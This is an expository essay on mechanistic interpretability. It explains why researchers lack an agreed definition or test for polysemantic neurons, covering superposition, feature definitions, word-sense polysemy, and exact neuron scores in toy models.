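# Why there is no agreed test for a polysemantic neuron

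## What polysemantic neurons are and what a definition would have to do

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of trained networks to try to explain how they compute their answers. Researchers have reported polysemantic neurons in image and language models and have based a good deal of theory and engineering on the finding, but they have no agreed test for whether a given neuron is polysemantic.

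### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers x from the layer before it and computes many weighted sums of that list. It then passes every sum, separately, through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One coordinate of the layer's output is then

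a = max(0, w · x + b),

where training has set the weights w and the offset b. That coordinate is a neuron, and a is its activation on the input. The neuron "fires" when a is high. A language model computes a fresh set of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the image models in this story compute theirs at every position in the picture.

The activations of a layer's neurons together give a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of the first to one part of the second. A single neuron is a direction that runs along one axis. Researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Many think that networks represent features as directions, though they disagree about what counts as a feature.

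In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use word embeddings as an example of a representation whose axes are arbitrary, so there is no reason to study them in particular. A word embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. If you multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix and build the inverse of that matrix into the weights that come next, the model's output stays exactly the same, although every coordinate now means something different.

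An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each axis separately. If two weighted sums are (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, and they usually use the word "neuron" only when there is one. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable without a privileged basis.

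A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that random directions in an image network often seemed interpretable too, though at a lower rate than single neurons.

### Reading a neuron from its examples

The usual way to find out what a neuron does is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that make the neuron fire most strongly. If the top twenty images all show curved edges, the neuron probably detects curves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the simplest method of explaining a component, but warns that it has substantial problems and treats the resulting explanations as hypotheses that still need testing.

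One problem is that things occur together in datasets. A neuron whose top images all show dogs might be detecting fur, eyes or lawns. For image models, a partial remedy is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it drove the neuron, which a photograph cannot guarantee. But a single optimised picture can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron whose optimised image looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Of several further images optimised to differ from each other, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the neuron detects fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly supported this reading, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

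More evidence led to a single answer for that neuron, but not for every neuron in the same network, an image classifier known as GoogLeNet or InceptionV1. Unit 55 of the layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. The 2017 article had no special word for such neurons. It described them as "strange mixtures of ideas" and presented them as a sign that neurons may be the wrong unit for understanding networks.

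The word came into use with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened a research programme called Circuits. The programme aimed to read algorithms off the weights that connect one neuron to the next. *Zoom In* describes the same unit as a polysemantic neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. It rejects the explanation that cars and cats share some subtle visual property, because a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts are each recognisable in the optimised images. Such neurons were a serious obstacle to the programme. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can consider one by one.

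The standard example in language models comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a very small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text.

Even the famous vision neuron has no agreed list of things it responds to. A 2017 description lists two kinds of animal face, including foxes, and car bodies. A 2020 description leaves out foxes and adds cat legs, and Bricken and colleagues mention only cat faces and car fronts. Nobody doubts that the neuron is polysemantic, but the number of things it responds to depends on how one groups the pictures.

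### The observation and one explanation of it

Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemanticity occurs, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what makes a neuron fire. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If each feature is rare, though, two seldom occur together, and the network gains more from the extra features than it loses to interference.

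Superposition leads to polysemanticity, because when a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. But polysemanticity does not imply superposition. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent only two features, with feature A producing the activations (2, 1) and feature B producing (1, 2). Both neurons fire for both features, but there are only as many features as dimensions, and the amount of each feature can be recovered exactly. Subtracting the second activation from twice the first, then dividing by three, gives the amount of A.

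Bricken and colleagues give a case that has more to do with how language models learn. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its data has four equally common features, A to D, with exactly one present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. The model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, as is standard in language modelling. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right every time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. The group developed this argument after training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time,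 which rules out superposition, and finding that the neurons still were not cleanly interpretable.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that finding polysemantic neurons does not show that superposition produced them. They cite a theoretical result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemanticity arises even though there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A test for polysemantic neurons therefore cannot simply use a measure of superposition.

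Superposition did inspire the sparse autoencoder, now the dominant tool in this work. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few active units, called latents, out of a large stock. An encoder computes how active each latent is, and a decoder multiplies each latent's activity by its direction and adds the results. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the original activations and penalises the total activity of the latents, so that most stay at zero. Bricken and colleagues expanded their 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they studied most closely. One latent responded to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent was active. No single neuron came close to picking out Arabic script as well. The method does not supply the missing definition, because researchers choose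 the number of latents (theirs ranged from 512 to 131,072) and somebody must still judge whether each latent has one meaning. The group looked for a simple measure of whether the autoencoder was working, found nothing satisfactory, and relied partly on manual inspection.

### Two undefined words

The glossary of *Zoom In* gives the usual informal definition, in which a polysemantic feature responds to "multiple unrelated latent variables" and a pure one responds to a single latent variable. (A latent variable here is an underlying factor in the input, not an autoencoder latent.) Most later writers replace "latent variables" with "features", so the definition depends on "feature" and "unrelated", neither of which has an agreed meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature without committing to any, and Sharkey and colleagues write that satisfying formal definitions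 remain elusive.

The word "unrelated" gets less attention but causes at least as much trouble. InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to dog heads facing left and to dog heads facing right, which earlier layers detect along separate pathways. Olah and colleagues count this as a legitimate neuron with several facets. Only the word "unrelated" separates it from the cat-and-car neuron, and a person has to decide that two views of a dog are related while a cat and a car are not. That is easy in these two cases, but harder for a neuron in the small language model that fires on a mixture of languages other than English. Bricken and colleagues read it as several languages sharing one neuron. Someone else could call it a detector of foreign text, with one meaning, and no fact about its activations would prove them wrong.

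More formal wording has not removed the problem. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if its activation is large on inputs for each of two distinct concepts, and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour associated with both. The causal requirement is a real addition, but "large" has no threshold, and "distinct" is weaker than "unrelated". Poodles and beagles are distinct concepts, so on a literal reading, a neuron that detects dogs and affects what the model does with both breeds would be polysemantic, which is presumably a result nobody wants.

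Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, do not treat the terms as fixed formal definitions. They point out that how a neuron is classified depends on which inputs are used, how they are evaluated and how finely meanings are divided. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if it is species. They use substitute measures and call for better definitions. The difficulty mostly disappears when researchers generate the data themselves from a known list of features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) could give each neuron an exact score this way, though the cut-off was still arbitrary. Researchers have no such list for networks trained on real text or photographs.

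### What a good definition would need

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, included this gap in a list of open problems for people entering the field. Problem 4.38 starts from a measure used in a study of the softmax linear unit, an activation function. In that study, people looked at a neuron's top examples for about a minute and said whether it seemed to have one meaning. Nanda asks for something more reliable or more scalable. The language models that Dravid and colleagues examined have up to about two million neurons. At a minute per neuron, one person would need about 33,000 hours to check that many, or more than sixteen years of full-time work.

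The first requirement is that a computer can apply the definition without a person deciding each case. A bad definition can easily meet this requirement. For example, a program could flag every neuron whose top examples contain more than one distinct word, but it would flag nearly all neurons.

Second, repeating the test has to give the same verdict, including with a fresh sample of inputs or another reasonable setting. Dravid and colleagues had an AI model judge vision neurons from their top images and varied the number of images from 2 to 50. The more images the model saw, the fewer neurons it judged to have a single meaning, and the results began to settle only at around 20 images. A neuron's second meaning may not appear among its first five examples.

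The definition must also fit the cases that nobody disputes. It should classify the cat-and-car neuron and the citations-and-Korean neuron as polysemantic, but not InceptionV1's curve detectors, for which Olah and colleagues gave seven separate lines of evidence. The dog-head unit is a harder test because its inputs look different but have the same meaning.

The last requirement is that scores be comparable between models. Neurons differ in activation range, so "fires above 5" may be a strict condition in one network and a lax one in another. Models also differ in width, in activation function and in the data that suits them. A score that shifts with any of these for reasons unrelated to meaning cannot be used to rank two models. Scores can be partly comparable without being repeatable. In the experiment with 2 to 50 images, the share of neurons that passed kept changing, but the gap between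 the two groups being compared held steady.

Without a definition that meets these conditions, nobody can count polysemantic neurons, which makes it hard to assess claims about how common they are. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons in vision models, Olah and colleagues wrote that the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction) is understandable. Two years later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. The two kinds of network may differ that much, or the two groups may have applied different standards.

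The same applies to attempts to reduce polysemanticity through training. Barez and colleagues describe a line of research that builds networks with sparser weights or activations in the hope of making their parts easier to interpret. To show that such a change reduced polysemanticity, a researcher must count polysemantic neurons before and after, using a rule that the change itself does not affect.

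## When different inputs count as one concept

Any rule for counting polysemantic neurons has to settle which of the things a neuron responds to are related. There is a simple argument that no rule can do this without outside help:

1. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to two or more unrelated concepts.
2. Whether two concepts are related depends on how one divides the world into kinds of things.
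3. Nothing outside the network makes one division the right one.
4. So a formal definition of a polysemantic neuron needs a further choice, namely which division to use.

The first premise is the usual informal definition. The second explains why the cat-and-dog neuron that Dravid and colleagues describe has one meaning if the category is mammals and two if the categories are species.

Checking which inputs activate a neuron can rule out some descriptions. If it fires only for cats and dogs, and not for other mammals such as horses and bats, "mammals" is the wrong description. But a researcher can then choose a narrower one, such as "furry pets that live indoors", and it is hard to say when such a description stops being a concept and becomes a list.

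Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, where they trained simple classifiers to predict over 100 properties of text from a few neurons at a time, in seven language models. Suppose a neuron fires on nearly every politician's name, but most of what it fires on is something else. On their reading, the same classifier scores could mean either that the neuron is highly polysemantic or that it detects something broader than politicians, such as political content in general.

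The third premise is plausible because people divide the world differently for different purposes. A zoologist groups whales with cats, while a sailor might group them with sharks. If a language had separate words for pedestrian gates and vehicle gates, its speakers might find the English concept "gate" an odd mixture.

Polysemanticity can still be defined formally relative to a chosen set of concepts, such as species or the entries in a particular dictionary. But two studies that chose different sets would be measuring different things.

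One reply is that relatedness comes in degrees, so a score could replace the yes-or-no verdict. This helps with comparisons. Cats are closer to dogs than to cars on almost any division, so the cat-and-car neuron would be more polysemantic than the cat-and-dog neuron on any sensible scale. A score helps less with counting polysemantic neurons, which requires a cut-off. The score also has to be based on something, and a tree of categories that people drew up is itself a division of the world.

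A more ambitious reply is to accept the third premise and look inside the network for the division between concepts. If later layers treat cats and dogs exactly alike, then arguably the network has one concept there, even if people have two. Researchers have built tests on this idea that examine a neuron's effects or try to split the neuron into parts. This approach may be the best hope for a definition that does not depend on human categories. But a network can treat two things alike for one purpose and differently for another. An image classifier could use the same "furry animal" signal for cats and dogs to rule out cars, and still have to tell cats from dogs.

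### Facets and separate meanings

In a basic method for detecting polysemanticity that Gurnee and colleagues describe, researchers collect the texts that strongly activate a neuron and sort them into clusters of similar texts. One clear cluster is evidence for a single meaning. Several clusters may mean that the neuron has several meanings, or that it has one meaning that covers different kinds of text. A neuron for cutlery, for example, would produce clusters for knives, forks and spoons. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron faceted, because its clusters share a meaning, and reserve "polysemantic" for a neuron whose clusters do not, such as one that fires for dice and poetry. They admit that this is "currently a subjective definition", since nobody has defined when clusters share a meaning, and leave the formal version to future work.

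Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the different kinds of image, or facets, that a single neuron responds to. They started with the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one of 1,000 classes. The "grocery store" neuron, for example, has to respond to rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. For each class, they took the network's late-layer activations on roughly 1,300 training images and reduced them to two dimensions. They then sorted the images into ten clusters and averaged the 15 images nearest each cluster's centre. They used each average as the starting point for an optimised image, which gave them ten pictures per neuron instead of one muddled picture.

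For these neurons, the people who labelled the training images decided which inputs are related when they put both produce and shopfronts in the class "grocery store". Even so, the network classified two of the optimised grocery-store images more confidently as "custard apple" and "fig" than as "grocery store".

Neurons in the middle of the network have no label to check them against. One of them seemed to respond to a blend of a turtle and a scuba diver, and its 15 strongest images also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be a "something underwater" neuron. They offered two explanations, which could both be true. The clusters may have been impure, and using more of them would have separated the turtles from the divers. Or the neuron may really have combined different things, or represented an abstract concept, because the network used it to recognise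 many classes. They tried two other visualisation methods, but neither settled the question.

Some of this is a matter of fact. If the neuron fired just as strongly for an empty blue sea, it would be detecting the setting and not the animals. But suppose it fires only when there is a creature in the water. Sorting by habitat then gives it one meaning, while sorting by kind of creature gives it several, and using more clusters would not help us choose between them. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters by hand and called finding the true number of facets an important open problem.

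### Concepts that the observer does not have

In the cases so far, the observer knew all the candidate concepts and only had to choose among them. An observer can also lack the concept that unites a neuron's inputs. Imagine a model that monitors a sealed container of gas. One neuron's activation rises when the gas gets hotter, and also when a partition is removed and two different gases mix at constant temperature. Both changes increase entropy, but a researcher who has never studied thermodynamics sees them as unrelated and records the neuron as polysemantic.

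The unit tracks entropy, which roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what can be seen from outside. Suppose the two gases are ideal and monatomic, with one mole of each, and start in equal volumes at 300 kelvin. Mixing them raises the entropy by 2R ln 2, where R is the gas constant. Heating the same two moles at constant volume from temperature T₁ to T₂ raises it by 3R ln(T₂/T₁). The two increases are equal when T₂ is about 476 kelvin. A unit that tracks entropy therefore responds equally to mixing the gases and to warming them by 176 degrees, because both change the quantity it tracks by the same amount.

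Showing that a neuron has one meaning only requires finding that meaning, but a verdict of polysemanticity may only mean that nobody has found it yet. Someone who later learns the right concept from physics could overturn that verdict without any change in the network. However, anyone could claim that any neuron has one meaning by appealing to a concept that nobody has discovered. One reasonable requirement is that the concept should predict something new, which "cats or cars" does not do because it covers only cats and cars. Entropy meets the requirement because it predicts that the neuron should fire when a gas expands into a vacuum, where entropy rises although temperature does not.

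The uniting property may also be one that nobody would think of naming. Suppose a small network receives a price x and a quantity y, both whole numbers from 0 to 3, and has to output their product. A layer of ReLU neurons cannot multiply directly, but it can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

It can build the squares from straight pieces. If s = x + y, then for whole numbers from 0 to 6,

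s² = max(0, s) + 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) + … + 2 max(0, s − 5).

That takes six neurons. The difference x − y takes six more, three for positive values and three for negative ones. For x = 3 and y = 2, the first group gives 5 + 2(4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 25 and the second gives 1, so the output is (25 − 1)/4 = 6, which equals 3 × 2.

The neuron max(0, x + y − 2), where x is the price and y is the quantity, outputs 1 when the price is 3 and the quantity is 0, or when the price is 0 and the quantity is 3. Someone who varies one input at a time would conclude that it fires for two different things, high prices and large quantities. Superposition plays no part, because the network has twelve neurons and only two variables to represent. The neuron has one meaning when described in terms of x + y, although an economist would not recognise the sum of a price and a quantity as a concept.

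Looking at a network's computation only helps identify its features once there is a rule for which combinations of inputs may count as one feature. In the example, the network squares the sum and never uses the price alone, so the computation seems to show the right division. But the neuron's weights are 1 on x and 1 on y, and a neuron that mixed two separate features could have the same weights. If any weighted sum may count as a single feature, then "cat plus car" may count too, and the famous vision neuron is no longer polysemantic.

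### Three definitions of a feature

A definition of "feature" could supply that rule. Elhage and colleagues considered three, and each leads to a different verdict on these cases.

The most permissive definition of a feature includes any function of the input. A neuron's activation is itself a function of the input, so every neuron would respond to exactly one feature and none would be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues objected that cat and car seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures of them. They also noted that the properties researchers find look like basic building blocks for reasoning about the data and form reliably across models.

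A second definition restricts features to properties that people can understand. Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this, defining a feature as an interpretable property that most humans would recognise. This definition gives the wrong answer for the entropy unit, at least if most people do not know what entropy is. Elhage and colleagues made the same objection using the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold might discover an important chemical structure that no chemist understands at first, and they wanted such a structure to count as a feature.

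Under the third definition, a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron, so people don't decide what counts as a feature. Curve detectors appear in vision models above a certain size, so a curve is a feature. If cats and cars share a neuron in one model, the hope is that a bigger model would give each its own.

Elhage and colleagues called this definition slightly circular. They also explained in a footnote that although every feature must get its own neuron at some model size, there may be no size at which all features have one. An arbitrarily large model could still hold a large share of its features in superposition. The definition therefore works for features that researchers have already seen in dedicated neurons, but doesn't help with those they have only seen in superposition or only suspect, which Elhage and colleagues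 said was much more common. Counting the meanings of a polysemantic neuron requires identifying features of this second kind.

Defining a feature as anything a large enough network would give its own neuron also leaves open how finely to divide concepts. Such a network might have one neuron for mammals, another for dogs and a third for poodles. All three would then be features, and a neuron that responds to dogs could be counted as responding to one feature or to dozens, one for each breed. Something like this may already happen. Gurnee and colleagues found that as language models grew, some features split into finer ones, some gained a dedicated neuron, and others stayed the same.

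Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with the third definition in mind but did not commit to it, because they thought it important not to settle on a definition too early. They cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how mathematicians revise their definitions as they work. They could leave the definition open because they mostly studied small networks whose features they had chosen themselves.

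Two years later, in Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah wrote that the earlier account had treated two claims as one: that each feature is a single direction, and that features add up and scale linearly. Olah revised the definition, keeping the second claim but allowing features to have several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, might form a continuous loop. Each point on the loop would give a direction with its own fixed meaning, so if every such direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many. A neuron that fires from Tuesday noon to Wednesday noon would then respond to infinitely many features, but if the whole loop were one feature, it would respond to only part of that feature.

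Olah suggested some evidence that could decide between them. If the network represents midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours a single continuous feature. This evidence depends on the network and not on anyone's categories, so in this case at least, it makes some sense to base the division on the network.

### The word "bank"

Inputs to a language model can also be related because they contain the same word. A neuron that fires for "bank" both in a sentence about lenders and in one about rivers might just detect the word, even though it seems to combine two unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) aims to measure how much of the overlap between unrelated meanings comes from shared words.

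They took 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have marked the meaning of each word. They then compared a model's neuron activations at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (lender) | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
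| **Different word** | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model the average similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To express the size of the effect, they defined a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (same word and meaning − neither).

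The name is a little misleading, because R is not the share of the overlap that comes from the word. Suppose sharing a word adds L to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds S, and the two effects add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found they roughly did. Then R = (L − S)/(L + S), and the word's share, L/(L + S), is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%. The largest model's average R of 0.45 corresponds to a share of about 73%.

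The effect is strongest at the start, as expected, since both sentences begin with the same embedding for "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the network does more than inherit this overlap, because R is higher in the first layer than in the raw embeddings. In GPT-2, though, R rises only from 0.713 in the embeddings to 0.735 in the first layer, and by the second layer it is already lower than in the embeddings. In BERT and ELECTRA, R is lower than in the embeddings from the first layer. The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the word dominates at first and the context gradually separates its meanings.

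They also applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences. For the flagged neurons, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form instead of involving different concepts in different words. They note that this is not an estimate for ordinary text, because they chose the inputs for their ambiguity. The same problem may still arise in ordinary text, since one estimate they cite is that more than 80% of common English words have several meanings.

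The effect on the number of polysemantic neurons is much smaller. Ait Hou and Hwa correct a neuron's polysemanticity score by subtracting a penalty if the neuron is a "form detector", meaning it fires consistently for a particular word and much less for others. The penalty is R for that layer times the layer's average score. In GPT-2, the correction removed the polysemantic label from 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and from 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound because they counted only the top 50 form detectors for each word. The correction also needs sentences whose word meanings people have already labelled, so nobody can yet run it on arbitrary text.

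Using those labels again requires deciding which meanings count as separate concepts. The meanings come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that arranges them in a tree, and Ait Hou and Hwa kept only pairs whose similarity score within the tree was below 0.50. The score treats relatedness as a matter of degree, so the cut-off is arbitrary, but moving it anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65 did not change the order of the four conditions. Changing a cut-off can leave a comparison intact even where it would change a count.

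For each neuron, they measured the distance between its average activations for a word's two meanings, relative to the spread within each meaning. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons separated the meanings strongly, while 67% of the form detectors hardly separated them at all. They call these neurons sense-blind. When they fixed neurons selective for a word's second meaning at their average activations, GPT-2's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 2.62 on sentences with that meaning and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Doing the same to an equal number of sense-blind neurons changed perplexity by less than 0.2 on both kinds of sentence.

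A neuron can be blind to a word's senses without detecting the word, however. A classifier identified the word roughly 85% of the time whether it used sense-blind neurons, selective neurons or neurons picked at random. In sparse autoencoders, between 18% and 36% of the latents active on ambiguous words were also sense-blind, and using four times as many latents in GPT-2 made little difference. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such latents as "monosemantic for a *word form*, not a *concept*". But their main example fires for 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and on almost half of all inputs, so it does not detect a particular word.

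If a neuron fires on every "bank" and on little else, whether it is polysemantic depends on what counts as a concept. Most people would recognise the presence of a particular word, so it is a feature in Gurnee and colleagues' sense, and the neuron is monosemantic. If only meanings count, the neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both lenders and riversides. Ait Hou and Hwa claim only that such a neuron is not evidence of superposition, which is compatible with both answers. The case shows that "unrelated" cannot just mean "having nothing in common", since the two inputs share a word. A definition has to say which kinds of shared property count, and the answer may reasonably vary with the purpose. Someone studying how a model's first layers process text could treat the neuron as having one meaning, but this would not work for someone trying to remove the model's information about lenders,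 because editing the neuron would also affect how the model processes text about riversides.

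## Exact measures when the features are known in advance

Without a list of features, it is hard to decide what counts as one concept. Researchers who create synthetic data can choose the features themselves, and can then define a polysemantic neuron with a simple formula.

Most of this work uses the kind of toy problem that Elhage and colleagues set up. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is one feature by definition. A feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the basic version, the features are independent, and a small network has to compress the list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* that we can confidently call a neuron polysemantic if it combines features that are independent and do not interact in producing the data.

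### Scoring a neuron by its strongest feature

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger used 512 features known in advance in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Each feature was usually present in one sample out of 64, so a typical sample contained eight. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of neurons was trained to recover the original values.

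To score a neuron, they gave the network each feature alone at full strength and recorded the neuron's activation. If h_j is its activation on feature j, the score is

r = max_j h_j / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_j)).

This measure divides a neuron's activation on its strongest feature by the sum of its positive activations on all features. The constant δ is 10⁻¹⁰ and only prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires.

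A neuron with responses of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to three features scores 0.9/1.0 = 0.9. One with responses of 0.5 and 0.5 to two features scores 0.5, and one that responds equally to all 512 features scores 1/512, or about 0.002. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten barely changes its score, so the score does not depend on a network's activation range.

They generally called a neuron monosemantic if its score was above 0.999, and said the exact threshold was arbitrary. This is strict, because a neuron passes only if its responses to the other 511 features add up to no more than about a thousandth of its strongest response. The neuron that scores 0.9 fails, although many people would say that it detects its first feature. Neurons can meet the threshold because ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative sum.

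The threshold made little difference in these networks because many neurons scored almost exactly 1. In one network, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, for a total of 513. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999, so a threshold of 0.9 would have counted those neurons as monosemantic too.

The threshold would matter more in some of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values. Many of those neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and one or more "secondary" features with smaller weights. Looking only at such a neuron's strongest activations would show almost only the primary feature. The researchers knew every feature and every weight, but they still judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was when they coloured their diagrams.

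With an exact score, researchers can test claims about what affects polysemanticity. Jermyn and his co-authors trained networks that differed only in learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. The networks ended up with the same error but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In this task, at least, a network could have far fewer polysemantic neurons without performing worse.

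The score has limits even when the features are known. It does not count meanings, so a neuron with one response of 0.5 and five of 0.1 gets the same 0.5 as a neuron that responds equally to two features. It also tests features only one at a time. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1), so that it fires only when features A and B are both strongly present. It does not respond to any feature alone, so it scores 0, the same as a neuron that never fires. This neuron arguably has a single meaning, "A and B together", which the formula cannot detect.

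### Scoring a neuron by its cluster

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) used known clusters of inputs in place of known features. Each cluster had its own centre and its own rule for turning an input into the correct answer. The researchers had the cluster labels but did not give them to the network.

They first looked for specialised neurons, whose weights line up closely with the directions that matter for one cluster. For a neuron specialised to cluster c, the monosemanticity score is

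M = (mean squared activation on cluster c) / (sum of the mean squared activations on every cluster).

A neuron that fires equally for all K clusters scores 1/K, which is 0.02 with 50 clusters and 0.04 with 25. A score of 0.04 therefore means no preference when there are 25 clusters, but is twice the baseline when there are 50. This makes scores hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of clusters.

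Abedsoltan and colleagues reported the share of specialised neurons that scored above one half. In their first experiment with 50 clusters, this share was 99.5% for networks with ReLU and 65.4% for networks with GELU, a smoother activation function. But only 22% of the active ReLU neurons were specialised, compared with 75% of the active GELU neurons. Neurons that were specialised and scored above one half therefore made up about 22% of all active neurons with ReLU and 49% with GELU, which puts GELU ahead. Neurons that are not specialised get no score, although some of them might also fire mainly for one cluster.

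Both scores are exact, but they often disagree. The table gives them for five invented neurons, treating each feature as a cluster of inputs that all produce the same response from the neuron.

| Responses to the features | Strongest response ÷ sum of positive responses | Share of squared activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, and five of 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
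| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, −1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Squaring makes weak responses count for less, so the second score is more lenient towards a neuron with one main feature. It also counts negative responses, which the first score ignores. If a neuron needs more than 0.999 on the first score or more than one half on the second to pass, the two rules give the same result only for the neuron with responses of 0.5 and 0.5. A complete list of features makes a definition possible, but someone still has to decide how much a weak or negative response should count.

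### Measures that describe features

Two other well-known formulas from toy models are sometimes treated as measures of polysemanticity, but they assign numbers to features and not to neurons. In a toy model, each feature i has a direction W_i, a list of weights with one entry per neuron. Elhage and colleagues measured how much the other features interfere with it as

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is zero if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can activate that direction as strongly as feature i does. They also defined a feature's dimensionality, roughly the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

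D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)².

The sum now includes feature i itself. A feature with its own dimension gets 1. Two features of length 1 that point in opposite directions get 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. Three that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle have dot products of −½ with one another, so each gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. Features in the trained toy networks often had values close to such fractions, including ¾ for the corners of a tetrahedron and ⅖ for a pentagon.

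Scherlis and colleagues called their version capacity:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

The capacity C_i equals D_i. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by the squared length of W_i. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues worked out how a small network with squared activations should divide this limited capacity among features. The most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share dimensions. Sharing only helps if the features have a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and it is high for features that are usually zero.

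Scherlis and colleagues call a feature polysemantic when its capacity is between 0 and 1, which means it shares dimensions with other features. Their conclusion that polysemanticity is more common when features are sparse is therefore about shared dimensions. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged but can completely change which features each neuron responds to.

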